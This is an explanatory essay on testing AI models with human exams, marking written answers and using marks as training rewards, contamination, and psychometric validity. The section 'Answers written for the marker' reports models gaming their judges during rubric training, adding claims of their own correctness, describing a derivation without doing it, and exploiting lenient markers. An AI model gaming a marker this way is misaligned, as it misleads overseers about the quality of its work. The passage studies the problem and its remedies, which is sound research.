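An exam is often only part of a university grade. In *The lazy student's dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) gave the free version of ChatGPT all the work from an aerospace control course at the University of Illinois in autumn 2024. According to AlphaGalileo's *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*, ChatGPT earned an A on structured mathematical questions and 62 on open-ended ones. Its semester grade was 82, a low B, against a class average of 84.85. As with GPT-4 on the bar exam, the overall result was similar to an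 ordinary student's, but performance differed greatly between kinds of question.

### Entrance exams in 2026

Since 2024, the Tokyo company LifePrompt has tested ChatGPT on the Common Test, a largely standardised exam that universities across Japan use for admissions. bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* reported that it scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on the subjects that applicants to one of the University of Tokyo's humanities programmes usually take. The 2026 model was GPT-5.2 Thinking. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 91.4%, according to Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions*.

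The publisher Obunsha (旺文社) found in its annual analysis, *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), that the overall human average fell that year, with harder papers in Japanese, informatics, one of the mathematics subjects and physics. An easier test therefore does not explain the last rise in model scores. The scores of the 464,000 people who took the test provide a check on its difficulty that most AI benchmarks lack.

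The University of Tokyo adds a second exam with written answers. LifePrompt gave this exam to GPT-5.2 Thinking too, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of cram schools, marked the written parts. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reported combined scores of 503 out of 550 for science and 452 for humanities. The best successful human applicants scored 453 and 434 respectively, according to Tokyo Weekender. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reported that the model got full marks in mathematics and that ChatGPT had fallen short in the university's exams in 2024.

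University examiners marked the human candidates, while cram-school teachers marked the model. Slightly more generous marking by the teachers could explain the model's 18-point lead in humanities, but their marking would have to be much more generous to explain its 50-point lead in science.

Toshin, a rival chain of cram schools, ran its own test on the University of Tokyo's second exam, and its parent company, ナガセ, published the results in *【東進調査】2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 came first with close to 90%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 also scored above 80% in both humanities and science. Applicants usually get in with about 60% across the two exams. All three models got full marks on the humanities mathematics paper, though they had some trouble interpreting figures.

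China's entrance exam, the gaokao, is far larger, with 12.9 million people registered in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). That June a Guangzhou newspaper, the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), gave the new papers to eight models. Two experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first on the physics track with 708 out of 750, according to the newspaper's *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). Spark X2 was also the only model to score above 700 on the history track. Both scores fall in the top band, for which Guangdong province withholds candidates' exact results.

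The newspaper assembled the questions from versions circulating online and used another province's geography paper because it could not get Guangdong's in full. It ran the models through their public websites and did not report whether it had switched off web search. A model that could search might have found worked solutions by then, so the totals are weaker evidence than totals from a sealed test. The models also had only one attempt at each question.

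In the same article, the mathematics educator Wu Kang predicted that AI would get full marks in gaokao mathematics in about a year. A week earlier, the technology outlet 智东西 had reported in *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored 150 out of 150 in gaokao mathematics and 142 out of 150 in Chinese.

### Exams as feedback for a developer

A syllabus sets out what a model should know, which makes it easy for developers to produce practice material topic by topic. People outside AI also accept the standard. A law firm understands a pass in the bar exam better than an MMLU score, which means little to anyone who does not work with models. Developers can also use past questions with an answer key to compute rewards for training. Written answers need a marker, which makes them slower and more expensive to use.

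The best protection that exams offer against contamination is that new papers are set each year. A model that finished training before an exam was held cannot have seen its questions, unless it can search the web. The questions are also hard to guess in advance. Before the 2026 gaokao, China's education ministry warned families about advertisements claiming that AI could predict the questions. One pupil told Xinhua that the questions are designed to make that kind of preparation ineffective. The same design should limit how much a model gains from memorising old papers, though the model can still learn their style.

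However, new exam papers don't come out often enough to guide development. The Common Test has one main sitting in January and a make-up sitting a week later, but the Olmo team needed a score after every trial run. Developers can reuse old papers between sittings, but those are public and tend to end up in training data. OpenAI's paired papers help only until staff have seen the second paper's results often enough to start tuning to it.

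A single exam is also a noisy measure of small changes. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the exams' multiple-choice questions before and after post-training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The average over all the exams rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, but AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7% and a chemistry competition exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. The microeconomics section had only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four answers and could easily be chance. A developer who had used only that exam might have concluded that post-training seriously damaged the model. Even the average shows almost nothing of how post-training changed GPT-4's behavior with users, which was the main purpose of post-training.

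Saturation is the larger problem for current models. GPT-5.2 Thinking got full marks in nine of the Common Test's fifteen subjects, including mathematics and chemistry, and its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. A saturated exam can still reveal that a new version has got worse.

Many of the marks that models still lose depend on the conventions of the exam. In the gaokao test, the best essay, by Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, earned 57 out of 60. 羊城晚报 reported that the teachers took off one point because it was too long and two for an ordinary theme and a weak ending. Spark X2 lost two of the 17 points on a final mathematics problem for using a symbol from university mathematics. Training a model to recover those marks would raise its gaokao score, but would teach it to write shorter essays and avoid mathematics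 it already knows. Developers who want more room for improvement have turned to questions written to be hard for models, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam.

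## How written answers are marked, and how marks become rewards

An answer key is enough to mark a multiple-choice paper, but someone has to decide how many marks a written answer gets. If developers train a model on those marks, the marker's habits influence what the model learns to write. Markers can compare the final answer with a known one, check the answer against a list of criteria, or give a single overall judgement.

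### Ways to mark an answer

Matching the final answer takes the least computation. A program can compare a number with the key in a fraction of a second, and it gives the same result every time. Matching is harder when a right answer can take several forms, such as 1/2, 0.5 and "one half". Testers then often use a model judge, a language model that replaces a human marker, to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Artificial Analysis marks HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, this way, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. For programming tasks, testers can run the model's code against a set of tests.

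Matching checks only the final answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the method fails for almost every other fraction.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points. The marker decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is usually the points earned divided by the points available. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics written by physicians, with deductions for harmful or misleading advice. Rubrics take more work than matching, because someone has to write one for each question and the marker has to check every answer against it. The score also leaves out anything the rubric's writer did not think to list.

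How points are combined also affects the score. GDP.pdf, a test about long documents, gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. A model that independently meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time would average 95% on a rubric that gives partial credit, but would pass only about 60% of the time under this rule.

An overall judgement is a single mark, such as 7 out of 10. It requires no rubric, and the marker can take account of padding or a stray error that no criterion covers, but markers may differ about what deserves a 7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on pairs of answers to HealthBench questions. Each pair contained an answer approved by a practitioner and an altered version of it. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher mark more often when they had a rubric, and smaller judges improved most.

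### How far markers agree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. OpenAI released 29,511 such judgements from HealthBench, each with verdicts from two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares these verdicts using macro F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "not met" equally and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Physicians scored 0.672 against one another, and the model judge Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians. The higher score does not make the model a better judge of medicine than a physician, because a marker that stays close to the majority view will agree with individual physicians more often than they agree with each other.

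Model judges also vary a lot in quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical criteria, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 92.6% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 61.9%. Qwen's errors were almost all generous, with credit wrongly given on 37.1% of the criteria and wrongly withheld on 1%.

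Markers that agree fairly well can still produce different scores. The judge in *MeditronFO* scored one model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's judge did on one part of HealthBench, but higher on the full set. Anthropic notes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that changing the judge on DRACO, a test of research reports, can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. A developer can therefore use either judge to rank versions of a model, but should not compare scores from different judges.

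### Marking the Mathematical Olympiad

Careful human marking takes a lot of work. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for pre-university students, contestants write proofs for three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, and markers follow an agreed scheme for each one. According to Wikipedia's *International Mathematical Olympiad*, each team's leader and deputy agree its marks with coordinators from the host country, and a jury settles any remaining dispute.

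The scheme gives credit for partial progress. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), one team's six members earned 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 and 1 on the third problem. Right-or-wrong marking would have given the last four the same score.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators marked its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI's model also earned 35 points, but AFP (2025) reported that three former IMO medallists marked its proofs.

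Several models got full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in July 2026. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported this result for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that RedNote said it had submitted the model's proofs to the IMO's organisers for marking. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

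| Year | Model | Points out of 42 | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | An OpenAI model | 35 | Three former IMO medallists |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to RedNote |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | Huawei announced the result |
| 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 42 | A panel of three models, then human experts |
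| 2026 | Four models that the investor Deedy Das tested | 42 each | Das announced the results |

Official marking shows that the proofs are correct, but not how a company produced them. In 2025 the IMO's president said the organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped.

Anthropic described its marking in the most detail. For each problem, a model wrote a rubric and staff checked it against published solutions. Claude Opus 5 then wrote four proofs per problem, and a proof counted as correct only if all three model judges accepted it. The judges accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts marked one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

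The experts' marks are good evidence for the score of 42, but weaker evidence that the panel can replace human markers. If a fifth of the proofs the panel accepted had been wrong, a random sample of six would still have been error-free about 26% of the time. The panel also rejected no proofs, so the experts had no rejections to check. Two of the three judges were earlier Anthropic models, which may miss the same errors as the model they were marking.

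A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so no expert has to mark it. Google DeepMind's silver-medal systems used formal languages in 2024, but experts had to translate the problems first and the computation took two to three days. Expert marking of ordinary written proofs remains slow and uncommon at research level. Nature described First Proof, whose results came out in June 2026, as the first test to combine research-level problems, questions absent from the training data and formal marking by mathematicians.

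### From four marks to a change in the model

The Olmo team's training method makes answers that score above their group's average more likely. It works with rubric marks as well as with marks of 0 and 1.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a language model what to take for a headache, and the model writes four answers, A to D. The table uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to avoiding a pitfall.

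| Criterion and weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding (1.0) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Suggests paracetamol (0.7) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adds that regular paracetamol can affect warfarin (0.3) | yes | no | no | no |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop warfarin (0.9) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mark (points earned divided by 2.9) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
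| Difference from the average of 0.69 | +0.31 | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.38 |

Training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. Suppose these are the only possible answers and each starts at 25%. If one step multiplied each probability by the exponential of that answer's difference from the average and then rescaled, the new probabilities would be about 33%, 30%, 21% and 16%. Real steps are usually much smaller, but training repeats them over many questions.

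If the marker checked only whether the answer recommended paracetamol, A, B and C would each get 1 and D would get 0. Training would then encourage C as strongly as A, even though C never mentions the danger of ibuprofen.

In either case, the whole answer receives one reward. If A contained a false sentence that no criterion covered, training would make that sentence more likely too.

### Exact answers first, then rubrics

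Exact answers made this kind of training practical at scale because it requires so many marks. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of about 20,000 medical questions, so a single pass produces about 320,000 answers. A physician who spent five minutes marking each one would need about 26,700 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. A program can check the same number of final answers against a key in very little time.

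Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such automatic checks instead of a reward model. But *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that RLVR's usefulness depends on having a known right answer. Medical advice and essays often have no single right answer.

Rubrics extend the same training to these tasks. RLVR is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, worth one point. A longer rubric can also help when a question is too hard for the model, because it can still reward the answer that made the most progress.

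Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Other models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers. The best rubric method achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, compared with training on overall marks from 1 to 10.

GPT-4o-mini also marked the final HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning what it gives marks for. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence of improvement because answers to that test are marked against a key.

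In a further comparison, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the marker had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

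Models can apparently do the laborious work of writing rubrics if they have a good answer to start from. In the best method, the marker read the criteria but gave one overall mark, which worked better than adding up marks for each criterion with fixed weights. Rubrics written for each question also worked better than a single generic rubric.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An exact check rewards a lucky guess or a faulty argument as much as a sound solution, so training can reinforce bad reasoning. *MathArena* (2025) shows that models can do much better on final answers than on proofs. The leading models outperformed the top 1% of human participants on the competitions it covered, yet models scored below 40% on the proofs of IMO 2025. This gap does not measure bad reasoning alone, because the IMO's problems are also unusually hard. The full marks of July 2026 show that the low proof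 scores were not a lasting limit.

Developers can reduce the problem by marking the steps as well as the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious steps even when the final answer is right. The survey also cites an experiment in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

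### Answers written for the marker

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the mark from a model judge as a sum:

mark = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the marks is random and tends to cancel out over many answers, but bias consistently favours certain features, such as length, flattery or an answer's claims about its own quality. Training can therefore teach a model to add those features, which raises its marks without improving its answers.

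In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of self-praise in a model's answers. They first trained the model to imitate answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric, then rewarded the smaller model for rubric marks on science questions. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases about their own correctness or compliance. One question required a derivation in physics. The judge gave full marks to an answer that described the derivation without carrying it out, included a claim to be at least 7,000 words long and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria."

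The researchers then told the same judge to mark the suspicious answers again and give no credit for bare claims. The model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so more than half of its original score had come from those claims.

Their main remedy changes the first stage of training. The smaller model writes its own answers, and learns to match the probabilities that a larger model, which can see the rubric, gives for each next token. After the same kind of rubric training, only 1.7% of this model's answers contained the suspicious phrases, and stricter marking lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. For the final comparison, a different judge also had to quote the passage that earned each content point, and the team checked that the quotation appeared in the answer.

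Most exploitation is less obvious. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as marker. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun earning credit and measured the share where all three models on a reference panel rejected the credit. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

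GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% agreement on medical criteria, measured on ordinary answers, did not show that it was reliable enough for training, which produced more and more of the answers that it marked wrongly. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the marker reached its best score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

The markers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Markers gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug without the required dose. They credited points the answer only implied. They also accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

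A better marker cannot fix a rubric that omits something important. Even when the model was trained with the stronger marker, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-5 on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions. The small model probably knew less science than GPT-5, and a similar weakness in the rubrics may explain its score, since they reward coverage and include no deductions.

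*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a remedy that requires little extra work. Each training step omits a random selection of the criteria, with the same selection omitted for every answer to a question so that the marks remain comparable. Omitting 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. On tests outside the training material, scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on HealthBench-Hard and 7% on ResearchQA. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training, and a developer could combine the two methods.

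Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rose and levelled off along with the reference panel's marks, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of them. A developer can calculate this likelihood without paying for a panel.

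### Errors in the key

Exact checks fail when the answer key is wrong. Suppose three of a model's four answers to a question are right and the fourth makes the same mistake as the key. The fourth gets 1 and the others get 0, so training discourages the right answers and encourages the wrong one. If no answer matches the faulty key, all four get 0 and the question only wastes computing time. A faulty key therefore does the most harm when the model already tends to make the same mistake.

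Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved substantially even when their rewards were spurious, so a rising test score does not prove that the answer key is sound.

Before testing Claude Opus 5 on ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version, Anthropic ran the original programs through the hidden tests. It dropped the 34 of 200 tasks in which the original scored below 0.9, and in the rest it counted only the tests that the original passed. Anthropic also corrected minor faults in the reference answers and marking of RiemannBench. That benchmark has only 25 mathematics problems, so one wrong reference answer can lower a model's score by four percentage points.

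Sometimes the answer key is right but the marking program fails to find the answer. In earlier tests on DRACO, models had to put their reports between two tags. Some left the tags out, so their complete reports were scored as empty. Anthropic now has the model save its report to a file and marks that file.

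## Whether a human test score means the same for a model

Universities, employers and psychologists use tests mainly because people who do well on them also tend to do well at other things, such as finishing a degree or learning a job. They seldom care about test questions, like matrix puzzles, for their own sake.

The inference from a test score to wider abilities rests on studies of people. Someone who knows many rare words has usually read a lot, and so can usually follow a difficult text. A language model may know the words without the abilities that tend to come with them in people, as the gap between the 2024 models' verbal and visual scores on the Wechsler test showed. The bar exam has the same problem, because it does not test whether a candidate can interview a client. Even for a law graduate, a pass is only indirect evidence of that skill.

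### Measurement invariance

Psychologists can compare two groups' scores if the test has measurement invariance, which means that members of either group with the same level of ability get the same score on average. For a simple test, we can write

score = a + b × ability + error

where a is the average score at an ability of zero and b is the number of points that each unit of ability adds. The two groups need the same a and the same b.

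Suppose that people's scores on a memory test follow 50 + 10 × ability, where ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among people. Models can look back at the questions in their prompts, so their scores follow 80 + 2 × ability. Ignoring measurement error, a model of average ability scores 80, which is three standard deviations above the human average, or an IQ of 145. Raising the model's ability by 1 would also add only 2 points to its score, compared with 10 for a person.

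In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave three psychological tests to ten models and small groups of people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already known to be empty. People scored 0.900 out of 1 from memory and 0.981 with a record of their moves, so most of their difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the image came with a text description of the same boxes. The test apparently measured memory in people, but in models it measured the ability to use information from images.

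The team also compared which versions of the tests each participant found hard. The typical correlation between two people was 0.787. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 came close, at 0.79 and 0.72, but the other eight models showed no similarity to people or did relatively better where people struggled. Only 11 people took part in this comparison. Still, the two models that resembled people were also the top performers, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve.

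A test can also fail to reflect ability because of how the test-taker has to answer. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose slow, limited means of communication would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test.

Human attitude tests can be actively misleading when given to models. For *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then had them do related tasks such as writing reference letters and recommending neighbourhoods. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people, but models with higher sexism or racism scores tended, if anything, to show less of that bias in the tasks. Attitude tests are an especially hard case because developers train models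 on how to answer questions about their views, and because the model describes its behaviour rather than doing the thing being tested, as it would with a puzzle.

### The case against IQ tests for machines

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their systems IQ tests, starting with IBM's Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a program had already done well on such tests, and that this was a reason not to use them on machines.

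Sanghi and Dowe's IQ test program came from an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. Given 7, 10, 13 and 16, it would check for a constant difference and answer 19. It also checked for other kinds of sequence and used the word list to find missing prefixes and suffixes. For types of question it could not handle, the researchers gave it the expected score for guessing. It beat the human average of 100 on some tests, though it could do nothing else.

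The test makers could respond by choosing questions that the program fails. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that this would turn the IQ test into a CAPTCHA, a test that separates people from current machines. The selected questions would have no particular connection with intelligence, and the makers would have to replace them as machines improved.

Their other objection is statistical. Psychologists judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, and its usefulness partly by its correlation with g, the general factor behind people's scores on many different tests. Both calculations need a population, and machines have no natural one, since anyone can write a program that solves the hard questions and fails the easy ones. Human results are no substitute, because a task such as completing number series can be closely related to g in people and still be among the easiest to program.

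The pair would prefer to calculate difficulty, for example from the length of the shortest program that generates a sequence. Hernández-Orallo had helped build such a test in the 1990s, and people's scores on it correlated strongly with their IQ results. But the 960-line program scored slightly better than people on that test too, so defining difficulty precisely did not solve the problem. The pair concluded that a test for unknown machines would have to assume much less about whoever takes it.

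The argument against interpreting a machine's test score like a person's is strongest for special-purpose programs. A modern language model can take an IQ test, write a contract and fix a program, so its IQ test score might tell us something about its other abilities. Researchers can now check whether it does, because hundreds of models have taken the same benchmarks.

### A general factor in models

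Suppose a thousand pupils take exams in ten subjects, and those who do well in one usually do well in the others. A single number for each pupil would then be enough to reproduce much of the table of results. Factor analysis is a method for finding such numbers, called factors, and calculating how strongly each test depends on them, which is called the test's loading. If one factor explains all the correlations between tests, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

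Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. A developer who wants to know which of two unrelated models is generally stronger may therefore learn nearly as much from a few benchmarks as from all ten.

When they tested ten models, the combined score on all three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on IQ-style matrix puzzles shown as images correlated at only 0.09. In people, matrix puzzles are among the best indicators of general ability. The low correlation is only weak evidence of a difference between people and models, though, because with so few models a correlation of 0.09 has a 95% range of about −0.6 to 0.7.

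A strong common factor also need not be anything like intelligence. If psychologists gave tests of reading, arithmetic and running to children aged 4 to 14, the scores would correlate because older children do better at all three. Model size could produce a common factor in the same way, since larger models usually do better on most tests.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning questions. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64. It fell to a still moderate 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted, so size explains only some of the correlation.

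Other shared causes could explain much of the rest. The study measures size by parameter count, which doesn't reflect the amount or quality of the text a model trained on. The models are also less independent than people in a norm group, because all 4,395 use only 64 architectures and many open models are modified copies of a few others. Kearns also points out that companies tend to release only models that did well in internal tests.

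The thesis goes further, arguing that a dominant factor in such data is mostly a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, the largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But that analysis also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%, and rescaling alone gave almost the same split. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, not the inclusion of size.

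Models' abilities also don't group together as people's do. Kearns describes a study of 591 models in which Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark tasks into abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. That grouping did not fit the data acceptably. The data instead fit a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variation, plus one factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

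A correlation between puzzle scores and other abilities across hundreds of models doesn't mean that a developer who raises one model's puzzle score will improve its other abilities. Children's reading and running improve together as they grow, but training for a race doesn't make a child read better. The correlation supports using a test to compare models that nobody prepared for it, but it is much weaker evidence about a model trained to pass it.

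### What benchmark makers check

Researchers could test these inferences directly by checking each new benchmark against similar tests and real work, but most don't. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that 35.2% came with a comparison to other benchmarks for similar abilities, 32.4% to people and 31.2% to a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

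Many benchmarks are also unclear about what they measure. The reviewers found a definition in 78.2% of the papers, and judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. It is hard to say whether a test measures "reasoning" or "harmlessness" if researchers disagree about what the word means. The percentages are somewhat uncertain, because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published outside the main conferences.

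### How researchers detect contamination

Developers can search their training data for text that matches a test, as the Olmo team and OpenAI did. Outsiders usually can't see the data, so they have to look for signs of a match in the model's behaviour.

One method is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the old questions and gets a share p of the others right. Its score on the old test is then

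c + (1 − c)p

Suppose a model gets 70% on the old test and 60% on the new one. If the two tests are equally hard, it would have got about 60% on the old test without memorising any answers. The extra 10 points are a quarter of the 40% it would otherwise have missed, so it has memorised about a quarter of the old questions. Tracking AI's offline puzzles also raised the problem of whether two sets of questions were equally hard. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and consider contamination the likely cause.

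Bean and colleagues also recommend adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to the test files. A model that can complete the string has probably trained on a copy of those files. This method can't detect training on copies with the string removed.

A model's reasoning sometimes contains details it could not have got from the prompt. The puzzles in ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, use coloured grids, which testers can give to models as numbers. A summary of the organisers' analysis, *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), reports that models matched the numbers to the right colours in their reasoning without being told which was which. This suggests the models had trained on ARC material, but not that they had seen the answers to the secret puzzles.

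### Practice and transfer

People who retake an IQ test usually gain a few points because they know what to expect. Psychologists don't normally treat this gain as a rise in intelligence, and examiners try to leave a long gap between tests. The tables used to convert raw scores to IQs are meant for people who have had little practice. A model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, far more than anyone in the norm group had seen.

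Very small systems can solve many ARC-AGI puzzles without general ability. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, gave its top paper award in 2025 to work on a network with about 7 million parameters. The network solved around 45% of the puzzles in the first version, but only about 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with no neural network and 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The program is closely related to the 960-line program of 2003.

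This evidence doesn't show whether puzzle training makes a general language model better at other work. Training on the Olmo team's MATH-style practice problems also raised scores on GSM8K, but MATH and GSM8K are both mathematics tests. A fair experiment would train one copy of a model on matrix puzzles and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then compare them on unrelated tasks such as summarising documents or fixing software. If only the puzzle score rose, it would no longer be a useful guide to the model's general ability.

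### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed ARC-AGI so that memorised knowledge would help as little as possible. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the final test puzzles secret.

The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Chen's system ran offline on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), so it could not have looked up the answers.

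The answers were secret, but the teams could still prepare for the format. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model each write programs that might transform the grids correctly and test them on the examples. Another stage then inspects and revises the answers. One of the submissions also used a model trained on records of earlier attempts. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices. The score therefore measures a system built for this contest, and the language model alone might do much worse.

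ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* reports that at launch people scored 100% and the leading models 0.26%. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Scores on the games depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when GPT-5.6 could also keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. Faisal gives the latest scores for both kinds of setup:

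| Model | Standard harness | Company's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

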